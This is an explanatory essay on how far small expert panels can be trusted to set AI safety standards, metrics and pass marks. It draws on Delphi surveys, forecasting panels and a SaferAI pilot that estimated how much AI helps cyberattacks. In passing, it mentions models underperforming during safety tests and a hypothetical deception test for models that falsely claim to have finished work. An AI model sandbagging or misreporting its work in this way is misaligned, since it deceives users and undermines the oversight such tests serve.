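# How much weight small expert panels deserve in setting AI safety standards and metrics

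## What expert panels are asked to decide about AI safety

An expert panel is a group of people whom an organiser chooses for their knowledge and asks to answer a set question. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, panels draft lists of what testers should check, estimate the probability of catastrophes, grade companies and advise regulators. Some have seven members and others several hundred. Companies and governments act on the results, so anyone who reads that a model "passed" or that experts "agree" is relying on the judgement of a fairly small, selected group.

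### Standards, metrics and thresholds

A safety standard is a written statement of what developers or evaluators of AI should do. Standards can be legally binding or voluntary. In July 2026, a network of nine countries and the European Union issued voluntary guidance on automated tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to Australia's Department of Industry in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guidance itself (NAAIMES, 2026) starts with the evaluator's objective, then moves to the choice of tests and the design of the protocol.

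A safety metric is a rule that turns observations of an AI system or company into a score or grade. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, seven reviewers grade nine AI companies on evidence for 37 indicators, and the institute averages their marks.

A threshold is the value of a metric or risk estimate at which somebody must take a stated action. Several AI companies once set thresholds, at least in form, by pledging to pause development if their models came close to certain red lines. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped those pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report which risks their panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. That 10% isn't a threshold,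 because no action is required when a risk reaches it, and they call it a reference level for comparing risks.

### Why the job falls to experts

Aviation regulators can base their numbers on decades of accident records. AI has a short record of incidents and its systems change within months, and tests only partly make up for this. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by more than a hundred experts, found that tests often fail to predict how a model performs in the real world, because scores are inflated or test conditions differ from actual use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, refers to this problem in its title. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) highlights the review's evidence that some models have begun to underperform during safety tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for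 Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes testing methods as still maturing.

Governments have to make decisions about AI safety despite a lack of incidents to learn from, and the UN describes them as doing so amid great uncertainty and often conflicting evidence. Experts can reason from partial evidence, such as an unpublished test result, a parallel with software security, or an argument about how competition affects caution. The lack of incidents makes their judgement necessary, but it also deprives them of practice. A weather forecaster learns by the next morning whether it rained, while someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 gets one answer, years later, and may not learn much from it.

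### Three ways of collecting judgements

A focus group is a moderated discussion among a few participants, often six to ten, that draws out their views and reasons. The moderator works from a short guide of open questions and follows up on whatever participants raise. Analysts then label passages of the transcript by theme. This produces a list, for example of failures that worry testers. How often an item came up is weak evidence of its importance, since one talkative participant can set the topic for an hour.

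In a Delphi study, members rate items anonymously over several rounds, see the group's earlier answers, and may revise their own. RAND, the American research institute, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to find out whether experts agree. Evals-consensus, an initiative on how to test AI models, now uses the method. The study measures agreement on each item. The organisers set a threshold in advance, say 75% of members rating an item essential, and call anything above it consensus. Scientists usually mean something stronger by "consensus". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement that rests on accumulated evidence, whereas a Delphi panel can reach its threshold without any new evidence.

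Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining experts' numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, and combining them. An expert might give a low, a middle and a high value for an unknown quantity. The organiser fits a curve to each expert's three values and averages the curves into one probability distribution, sometimes giving more weight to experts who did well on practice questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project, also collects answers as probability distributions. It asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts, on average, gave a 35% chance to an effect on the scale of electricity, 24% to one on the scale of agriculture, and 11% to something larger still, with the rest on smaller effects.

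### Four kinds of question

In a hypothetical case, a national testing agency appoints twelve experts to write a checklist and set a pass mark for testing whether AI models deceive their users. Five are university researchers, three work for AI companies, two test models for a living, one is a lawyer and one represents consumers. The agency counts an answer as deceptive if it conflicts with the model's own logs, such as a claim to have checked a user's records when the model never opened them. Government offices may use only models that reach the pass mark. The checklist is a standard, the share of test conversations with a deceptive answer is a metric, and the pass mark is a threshold.

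The twelve panel members first decide what the tests must cover, which is where their expertise is most useful. If one tester has seen a model report finishing a task it hadn't done, that failure belongs on the list even if the other eleven have never seen it. The risk is leaving something out, so a varied panel helps more than a uniformly distinguished one. The network behind the July guidance had already produced such a list. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight principles that the network's members agree on, including that evaluators should state their objective before testing, report their uncertainty, and consider how a system performs across languages and cultures. The members left other questions open, including whether a test needs an explicit account of how the thing it measures could lead to harm.

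Panels may be asked to estimate a fact or a probability, such as how often a model that passes a test will deceive people in ordinary use. That question has a right answer, although nobody knows it yet. Knowing the subject helps, but so does forecasting, a separate skill that can be tested by comparing forecasts with outcomes. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task, measured in human working time, the best model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. One result can't establish whether experts forecast badly in general, but a list of principles never gets this kind of check against outcomes.

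When a panel rates a particular system or company, access to information matters most. A professor of machine learning who has not seen a model's logs may judge it less accurately than a careful non-expert who has. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that frontier companies hold most of the privileged information. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index worked from public material and a company survey. They also chose their own weights when grading, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about a company and still grade it differently.

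Expert panels are also asked to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a panel of twelve experts estimates that a model which just reaches the pass mark would deceive a user in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. If government offices hold 5 million conversations a day with it, about 500 a day would be deceptive. The experts can defend the estimate and explain how much delay a stricter mark would cause and how many useful models it would exclude. But computer science can't settle whether 500 a day is tolerable, or how to weigh the people the model misleads against the people it helps.

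Medical guideline panels have faced this problem for longer. *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Djulbegovic and Guyatt, 2019) gives the example of chemotherapy that causes harm and prolongs life only a little. Two patients who accept the same figures may reasonably choose differently, and a panel that recommends the treatment has in effect chosen for both. Djulbegovic and Guyatt conclude that contrasting "evidence-based" guidelines with "consensus-based" ones is misleading, because both need consensus.

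Such choices are easy to miss when they are presented as technical ones. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *The Standards Metaphor* that talk of "standards" is useful in some parts of AI and obscures important policy decisions in others. Even a question about probability can contain a value judgement. In their survey, Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths, a loss of 100 billion dollars and the collapse of democracy worldwide in the same top category of harm, though they concede that these may not be equivalent.

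Experts also cannot simply stand in for everyone else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 42.0% of the public. Part of that gap may come from different forecasts and part from different ideas of what counts as positive, but the figures don't show how much comes from each. Either way, the median user may disagree with a pass mark that the median expert accepts.

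There is a decent case for letting the experts choose the pass mark anyway, because somebody has to, and if the panel declines, the companies under test may well do it instead. As a middle course, the panel could set out several pass marks with the likely consequences of each, and leave the choice to a body that answers to the public. The panel would have to report the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of any recommendation. GRADE, a rating system for medical guidelines, does this, and Le (2026) borrows the separation for security research in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*. The twelve could then report that they are fairly sure of the 500 but split over whether to accept it.

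### What experts have seen and what they conclude

Medical guideline writers make a further distinction that applies to all four questions. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, separate expert evidence, which is what an expert has observed or experienced, from expert opinion, which is the expert's view of it. For example, a surgeon who reports operating on 100 men with prostate cancer, none of whom died of the disease, is giving evidence, while the surgeon's conclusion that the operation works is an opinion. That opinion may well rest on those 100 patients, but it leaves out what would have happened to them without surgery, and someone who hears only the conclusion cannot ask about that.

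Schünemann and colleagues want panels to collect expert evidence much as they would collect research, by asking set questions on a standard form before the meeting and appraising the quality of the evidence. They tried this for a rare and dangerous clotting disorder that had been little researched. Experts wrote down how many patients they had seen and estimated how much each treatment had helped. The organisers pooled the forms and rated the result as evidence of very low certainty, because memory is selective and the numbers were small. They used it anyway, since individual doctors were already basing treatment on even fewer cases. The approach takes time and can lead panels to give recollections too much weight, though its proponents expect panels to trust experts' opinions less once they see the basis for them.

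Not everyone separates expert evidence from expert opinion. *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines*, a study of 98 scientific societies, treats expert evidence as one form of expert opinion. *The Semmelweis Framework* builds on the same broad definition, which includes clinical experience, indirect evidence and reasoning about mechanisms. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since the study of 98 societies also favours collecting experience in a structured way. For AI panels, the narrower definition, which excludes expert evidence, is more useful because it makes clear what a reader should ask for.

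If one of the two testers among the twelve says that a certain model is deceptive, the chair should ask what the tester saw. An answer such as "In 300 conversations it claimed 14 times to have finished work that it had not done" lets the other eleven check who wrote the prompts, which version of the model answered, and whether 14 is a lot. They may also be able to rerun the conversations, which a surgeon cannot do with past cases. The three company employees pose a harder problem, because they may have seen more than anyone else on the panel but be the least free to disclose it. The panel would then get their opinions without the evidence. Schünemann and colleagues count patients as experts on how treatment feels and which outcomes matter to them, and users whom a chatbot has misled know something comparable about the harm.

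### Four qualities that come apart

People who call a panel "good" may be referring to its reliability, validity, calibration or legitimacy. Reliability is how consistently a procedure gives the same answer when repeated with the same or similar experts. Validity is how well a metric or judgement captures what its makers say it captures. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of many events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. Legitimacy is how far the people who must live with a decision accept the panel's standing to shape it. It depends on who appointed the members, what interests they have declared and whether those affected had a hearing.

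Reliability is the easiest property to achieve on its own. If the twelve scored each model by counting the pages on deception in its developer's safety report, any other panel would arrive at the same score, but it would measure almost nothing about deception. Stated commitments have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute's index found that leaders' reassuring statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from how the companies behaved, so such statements are a poor guide to practice, even if reviewers can check them consistently. A question can also be relevant but unreliable. "Does the model mislead people about things that matter to them?" is very close to the right question, yet two groups of graders could read the same transcripts and disagree.

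A panel's forecasts can be well calibrated even when the test is bad. The twelve might predict each new model's score to within a point while the test misses every deception that emerges only in long conversations. Good calibration also doesn't give a panel the right to decide what is acceptable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecasting panel includes 60 superforecasters, people identified in earlier tournaments for their accuracy. They may well be the best people to ask how often a model will deceive someone, but nobody chose them to decide how much deception the public should accept.

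The Secretary-General recommended the 40 members of the UN's panel on AI from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them. The UN requires them to disclose their interests. The selection process and disclosure rule are strong reasons to hear the panel's views, but only a record of forecasts could show whether events its members give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

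### Panels at work in 2026

The two main official panels keep mostly to questions of fact. The UN panel reports each year on evidence about AI outside the military domain, and will not set rules or prescribe policy. The EU's Scientific Panel is more closely involved in enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced its appointment on 1 June. The panel can request information and formally alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It also advises on how to classify general-purpose models, and on 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on incidents in which people lost control of models. A separate Advisory Forum brings in industry and civil society.

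Some people serve on several panels. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned, according to its notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Agreement between these bodies is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement between bodies with no members in common.

| Panel | Convened by | Size | Task |
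|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel under the AI Act | European Commission | 60 | Advise on general-purpose models; alert officials to systemic risks |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN | 40 | Assess the evidence every year |
| International AI Safety Report | UK government | Over 100 | Review the science of AI safety |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Forecasting Research Institute | Over 330 experts, 60 superforecasters | Forecast AI's progress and effects |
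| Delphi study of AI risks | Saeri and colleagues | 272 | Rate 24 risks and who should address them |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | 7 | Grade nine companies |

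## Checking who was on the panel and whether there were enough of them

The panel sizes in that table mean little on their own. A reader also needs to know whom the organisers counted as an expert, how many people they invited, who refused or left, who funded the panel, and which employers and schools of thought are missing. If a report leaves this out, it's reasonable to assume that the organisers mostly asked people they already knew.

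### Who counts as an expert

Organisers can sometimes define who counts as an expert in a way that outsiders can check. *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005) describes a patient safety study that sought people who knew both hospital safety and the criteria for the Baldrige award, an American prize for well-run organisations. Examiners for the award qualified, as did senior administrators at hospitals that had won or applied for it. About 100 people in the country met the definition, and 23 joined.

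AI safety has no such register. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts which of 27 measures would reduce the risks from large AI models. They looked for people with recognised contributions, such as influential papers or leadership roles, and found names through Google Scholar, papers they considered influential, colleagues and professional networks. It's hard to see how else to build a list in a young field, but a team with different colleagues would have contacted different people.

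How an organiser defines an expert can also tilt the panel's answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts who fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. An organiser who admits only people who know those concepts will therefore exclude many of the least worried, while one who selects by machine learning publications will probably keep more of them. Neither rule is obviously wrong, since a single survey can't show whether learning the concepts makes people worry or worry leads people to learn them.

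All five university researchers on the twelve-member panel that will write the deception checklist could belong to the same school of thought. Readers couldn't tell from the list of members, which gives only their employers. The agency could ask candidates two or three questions on which researchers in the field are known to disagree, and publish the spread of answers along with the names.

### Who was asked and who answered

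Uuk and colleagues approached 303 people and 76 answered, a response rate of 25%. They published the make-up of both groups as percentages, which are converted to headcounts below.

| Group | Approached | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| Academia | 114 | 31 | 27% |
| Non-profits | 103 | 30 | 29% |
| Living in the US | 164 | 31 | 19% |
| Living in the UK | 47 | 17 | 36% |
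| Senior | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| Junior | 36 | 14 | 39% |

People in industry were less than half as likely to answer as academics, and senior people were half as likely as junior ones. Uuk and colleagues suggest that the experts most concerned about AI may have been the most eager to take part, but the sample is so small that they have little confidence in any explanation.

Industry made up 17.2% of those approached but 7.9% of those who answered. Restoring its original share would lower total support for a measure by at most about nine percentage points, even if everyone in industry opposed it and everyone else supported it. Incident reporting, the most popular measure, had between 70% and 91% agreement depending on the type of risk, so it would keep a clear majority. This correction assumes that the six people from industry who answered resemble the 46 who didn't.

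The results on feasibility are less reliable. At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible, and company engineers are most likely to know if that's wrong. The panel also had few specialists in some of the risks. All 76 experts rated how well each measure would protect critical infrastructure, but only about eight specialized in it.

Before the survey, 15 people at a Center for Human-Compatible AI conference rated an earlier list of 37 measures, and the team used their ratings to refine the list that the 76 voted on. Anyone asking why a measure is missing therefore needs to consider those 15 people as well.

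A response rate of 25% is low but not unusual for a large mailing. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (Manyara, Purvis and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey on the reporting of clinical trials in which about 1,500 people were invited and 384, or about 26%, completed the first round. Other recent surveys of this kind had higher response rates, from 61% to 93%, and 11% to 33% of participants then dropped out before the last round. Drop-outs can matter more than refusals because members who find themselves in a minority may be the most likely to leave, and their departure raises the measured agreement even if nobody has changed their mind.

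### Employers, funders and other interests

Declarations of interest are an unreliable guide to people's actual interests. Medicine has the longest experience with this problem. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* compared 45 guidelines with outside records and found conflicts for 135 of the 254 authors. Only one of the guidelines carried a disclosure statement. Organisations also don't always follow their own rules about who sits on a panel. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* looked at 41 organisations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts. Twenty-five of them had published a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies.

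Industry ties also go undisclosed in research on technology. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that about one in five prominent papers on social media disclose ties to industry, though about half have ties that an outsider can find. Part of the reason may be confusion over what to disclose. Most scientists know that they should report payments and shares, but *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that they disagree on whether to declare past funding, special access to data, or collaboration. In AI policy, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the seventeen people who wrote an article on how to regulate AI had undisclosed commercial affiliations. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies.

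It's less clear how much such ties change what panels recommend. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which guidelines whose authors had conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to make favourable recommendations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the data are consistent with either no bias or a large one. Given this evidence, it makes sense to ask panel members about their interests and check the answers, but conflicts among some members are a poor reason to reject a panel's work.

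Strict exclusion would also deprive an AI panel of what its company members have seen. The agency could let the three company employees give evidence and comment on drafts, but not vote on a pass mark that their employers' models must meet. It should check the other members' interests too. The two professional testers stand to gain if the checklist requires outside testing. Advocacy groups also have positions to defend. Three of the six people who wrote the mitigation survey, for example, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. A reader who would give a company's survey less weight because of the company's interests should give this one somewhat less weight too.

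### What twelve votes can show

Suppose ten of the twelve panelists (83%) rate an item on the checklist essential. If the agency had drawn the twelve at random from all experts, the Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions in small samples, would run from about 55% to 95%, so support among experts in general could be anywhere from a bare majority to near unanimity. But the agency did not draw them at random, and the interval accounts only for chance in the draw, not for a slanted invitation list. The true uncertainty is therefore wider, by an amount nobody can calculate.

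When support among all experts falls below a fixed consensus threshold, a small panel is more likely than a large one to reach the threshold by luck. If the threshold is 75% and 60% of all experts favour an item, a random panel of twelve will produce the required nine or more votes about 23% of the time. A random panel of forty would need at least thirty votes and would get them only about 4% of the time. With forty such items on the draft checklist, the panel of twelve would pass about nine by luck, and the larger panel would pass one or two.

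A panel can also reject a well-supported item by chance. An item that 80% of experts favour would miss the threshold about 21% of the time with twelve members and 16% with forty. Enlarging the panel helps less in this case because 80% is so close to the threshold. Publishing the vote on every item would help readers see which ones passed or failed by a single vote.

Manyara and colleagues used real ratings from three large health surveys, with 175, 333 and 553 usable participants, to test how panel size affects results. They had a computer draw 1,000 smaller panels of each size from the surveys and counted how many items got the same median rating as in the full survey. Panels of 20 matched it on 68% of items, panels of 40 on 76% and panels of 60 on 81%. Going from 80 to 160 members added only three percentage points. They recommend 60 to 80 members for a mixed panel, or 20 to 30 from each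 group when the organisers study groups separately.

By that standard the agency's panel is far too small, though the standard is strict. A median that moves from 7 to 8 on a nine-point scale counts as a failure even if the item stays on the list. More importantly, the test uses the full survey's result as the right answer, so it measures only reliability, and a panel of 500 people who shared a misconception would pass easily.

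Organisers of small panels like to cite a more reassuring study by Akins and colleagues, which found that the ratings of a 23-member panel stayed stable when a computer resampled them 1,000 and 2,000 times. But each resample could only reuse answers the 23 had already given, so it could not introduce an opinion that none of them held. The researchers had also chosen the members for their similar training. The result suggests that a small panel can reliably represent the views of one well-defined school, but it doesn't show whether those views are right.

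Smaller panels are also more likely to leave possible failures off a list. If a tenth of all experts have come across a certain kind of deception, a random panel of twelve will include at least one of them 72% of the time, and a panel of forty will 98% of the time. Interviewers often stop at saturation, when further interviews yield nothing new, but when they reach it also depends on whom they interview.

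Organisers usually seek fewer experts when they want numerical estimates. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of studies for clinical trials, reports that common protocols recommend four to ten experts, because larger groups become hard to manage and the individual estimates may be worse. It also found that few studies explained why they chose the number they did.

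### Errors that experts share

The average of a panel's guesses is closer to the truth than a typical guess when some members guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. When everyone errs in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the shared error, which limits how much extra members can help.

Suppose each of n experts estimates the same quantity, and each one's error has variance s², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two experts, so that r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average adds up n terms of s², one for each expert, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair, then divides by n²:

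variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but the first part, s²r, stays however many experts join. Since m independent experts would give an average with variance s²/m, setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r at 0.3, ten experts count as 2.7 independent ones. The twelve count as 2.8, and the 272 members of Saeri and colleagues' panel would count as 3.3, which is the most a panel of any size can reach.

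| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 12 experts | 40 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12 | 40 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Hogarth had reached an equivalent result in 1978. He found that the correlation between a group's average and the truth equals the typical member's correlation with the truth times the square root of the effective number.

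Hogarth's version can help an agency choose panel members. If twelve strong experts make judgements that each correlate 0.5 with the truth and 0.6 with one another, the average of their judgements correlates about 0.63 with the truth. For twelve weaker experts, whose judgements correlate 0.4 with the truth but only 0.2 with one another, the figure is about 0.77. An agency with one seat left may therefore do better with a decent fraud investigator than with a sixth excellent machine learning researcher.

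Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects some measurements of r in practice. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine each forecast the year's advertising from the same five facts, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If those numbers went straight into the formula, a second economist would add very little.

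But these are correlations between forecasts, and the formula requires correlations between errors. Two excellent forecasters will agree closely because both are close to the truth. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, makes this point and measures something closer to what the formula requires. He used 40 panels, with 698 experts in all, who had answered questions with known answers, and looked at where each true value fell within each expert's stated range. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. At that level, the twelve would count as 2.3 independent experts, and no panel of any size could count as more than 2.6.

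Nobody can measure r for the chance of an AI catastrophe without outcomes, so the 0.3 used above is an assumption. The real figure may be higher. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agree mainly because the pieces of information they rely on are correlated, and AI experts tend to read the same test results and company reports. If all twelve members judge a model from its developer's safety report, an omission in that report misleads all twelve. The agency could reduce the overlap by having some members work from raw transcripts and others from user complaints before they discuss their findings.

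Real errors can also be more extreme than the formula assumes. Cooke found that percentage errors in expert forecasts have very fat tails, which means huge misses occur often enough to keep the average error from stabilizing as forecasts accumulate. One panel's average was off by eight orders of magnitude. With errors like that, one member's mistake can outweigh eleven sensible answers in a mean, so a median is safer.

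### Small groups chosen on their record

Extra members add little once errors overlap, so a few good ones might do better than a crowd. Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), a draft of work they published in 2014. They used about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts that professional economists had made of six American indicators between 1969 and 2009. For each question, they ranked the judges by earlier accuracy and averaged the top few. Groups of three to six consistently beat the single judge with the best record and at least matched the average of all the judges.

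Relying on the one person with the best record is risky because records are noisy. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate forecaster among roughly 50 economists in the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, his forecasts ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation. Picking several people with good records protects against this, since the organiser only has to find some of the better judges, not the best one.

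Later work supports this. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* used 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 events. Giving weight only to people whose presence had improved the group's accuracy produced better forecasts than averaging everyone's. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) also advises managers to pick small, select groups of forecasters. Cooke found no strong relation between panel size and accuracy, and advises readers to "look for better experts not bigger crowds".

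A select crowd's advantage depends on knowing who judges well. These studies ranked people by the accuracy of their earlier answers. Without such a record, according to Mannes and colleagues, people rely on confidence and talkativeness, which are poor guides. Members of most AI safety panels are chosen for their reputation, publications and availability, so we can't assume a panel of seven has the advantage of a select crowd merely because it is small. The agency could gain some of that advantage by asking candidates to predict the results of twenty tests it is about to run, and giving more weight to those who do well.

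Another argument for small groups requires no record, but it applies to votes, not averages. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, used simulations and mathematics to show that moderate-sized groups often do best across a mix of easy and hard questions. A majority vote magnifies whatever tendency the voters have. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, with the obvious answer to the hard ones being wrong, and each member is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. One person is right 60% of the time overall, a majority of five 63%, and a majority of 41 only about 55%, because the larger group is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

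The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, puts the best group size for such choices at around five to seven randomly selected people. Galesic (2017) notes that when a group averages its members' estimates of a quantity, a larger group always has a smaller error, as long as it is diverse. Twelve people are therefore about the right number, or slightly too many, to vote on whether a transcript shows deception. More members would help the panel estimate how often deception happens, provided the new members don't make the same mistakes as the twelve.

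### How SaferAI's twenty experts became five

Most of these problems appear in one small study, which deserves credit for publishing enough detail for a reader to find them. In March 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk, released a pilot that tried to turn test scores into a probability of harm (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). Its scenario is a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large American company's systems and now tries to create and install malicious software. Without AI, the group succeeds at this step 25% of the time, a figure that professional forecasters supplied in another study.

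The experts estimated how far that chance would rise if the criminals had an AI model of a given ability. The organisers defined ability using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles with the fastest human team's solving time for each. They picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked how far the chance would rise if each were the hardest the model could solve.

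The organisers invited twenty people who knew both cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend. Nine joined the two-hour online workshop, two left after the first hour, and seven answered every question. The organisers later excluded two participants because conversations confirmed that they had misread the question. The appendix lists seven experts for the first two puzzles and five for the last three, which is consistent with this account if both excluded participants had stayed to the end.

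The organisers split the experts into two groups that talked separately. For each puzzle, members had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. These are the final estimates from the appendix, in per cent:

| Fastest human time | Experts | Group A | Group B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 7 | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 | 28 |
| 42 minutes | 7 | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 28, 28 | 36 |
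| 2 hours 3 minutes | 5 | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 | 35 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 5 | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 | 48 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 5 | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 | 58 |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that models able to solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The higher range is based on five people's estimates. On the hardest puzzle, none of them gave a final answer between 38% and 70%, so the mean of 58% doesn't match anyone's view. The mean also depends on three of the five being in group A. With two in A and three in B, and the same average within each group, it would have been about 52%.

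Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The groups' average final estimates were about one point apart on the first puzzle and 34 points apart on the last. One member of group B lowered their estimate for the first puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion. Members may have been persuaded by a good argument or may have just followed whoever spoke first, and two groups are too few to tell. Either way, the five final answers are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

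If two of nine specialists misread a question badly enough to be excluded, others may have misread it slightly. Murray and colleagues noticed members working from different assumptions, for example about whether the model solves a puzzle once or every time. The appendix doesn't include the excluded answers, so readers can't check how much removing them changed the result. It's better to publish the averages with and without them.

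The pilot cites Akins and colleagues to defend its small sample. But their panel was more than three times as large, and its members had similar training, whereas SaferAI deliberately mixed people from different kinds of organisation. The nine participants who agreed to be named came from organisations including Cisco, the French research institute Inria, and the American and British governments. None listed an AI developer as an employer, and one co-wrote the paper. Participants who could accept payment got $200, which is unlikely to have swayed anyone.

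Murray and colleagues present the work as a pilot and ask for larger samples and more time. They also suggest that its curve could give indicative estimates for future models, which is a lot to base on five people. The disagreement the pilot uncovered is more useful, because an experiment could settle part of it by giving some would-be attackers a model and others none, and comparing their results on realistic tasks. Until someone runs that experiment, a regulator who set the threshold at a 50% chance of success would find that group A's estimates cross it at the fourth puzzle and group B's never do.

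## Judging a list of risks or criteria drawn from focus groups and interviews

The experts in SaferAI's pilot answered questions that the organisers had already written. Organisers often get questions or checklist items from focus groups or one-to-one interviews. A list made this way shows that somebody holds each concern, and often why. It gives little evidence of how common a concern is among experts, and none about concerns that nobody raised.

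### From a conversation to a list

Hennink, Kaiser and Weber (2019), in *What Influences Saturation?*, describe the process in unusual detail. They used focus groups that had helped to plan a diabetes prevention programme for South Asian adults in Atlanta. The organisers recruited participants through local South Asian magazines, health fairs, shopping centres and community organisations, and ran separate groups for younger men, older men, younger women and older women. A moderator of the same sex asked each group open questions about diabetes, diet and exercise for 60 to 90 minutes.

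Analysts then read the transcripts and gave each issue a code, a short label for one idea, such as "food taste". They wrote a definition for each code, with instructions for using it and an example from the transcripts. This codebook lets a second analyst label the same transcript and compare results. When two analysts disagree, according to *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006), the team discusses the code, rewrites its definition and, where necessary, labels the transcripts again. Good agreement after these revisions makes the labelling reliable, though not necessarily valid.

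The next step is to merge codes into broader themes. Suppose the testing agency interviews its twelve experts before they draft the deception checklist. One has seen a model claim to have run a test it never ran, another has seen a model cite a file it hadn't opened, and a third has seen one report an email as sent when it had failed to send. An analyst could turn these into three checklist items or merge them into "false reports of finished work". There's no agreed level of detail. Guest and colleagues have met researchers with more than 500 codes, while others get four or five themes from a large set of interviews. Merging keeps a checklist short but can hide a failure that needs its own test. If the final score is an average over items, splitting makes false reports of finished work count three times.

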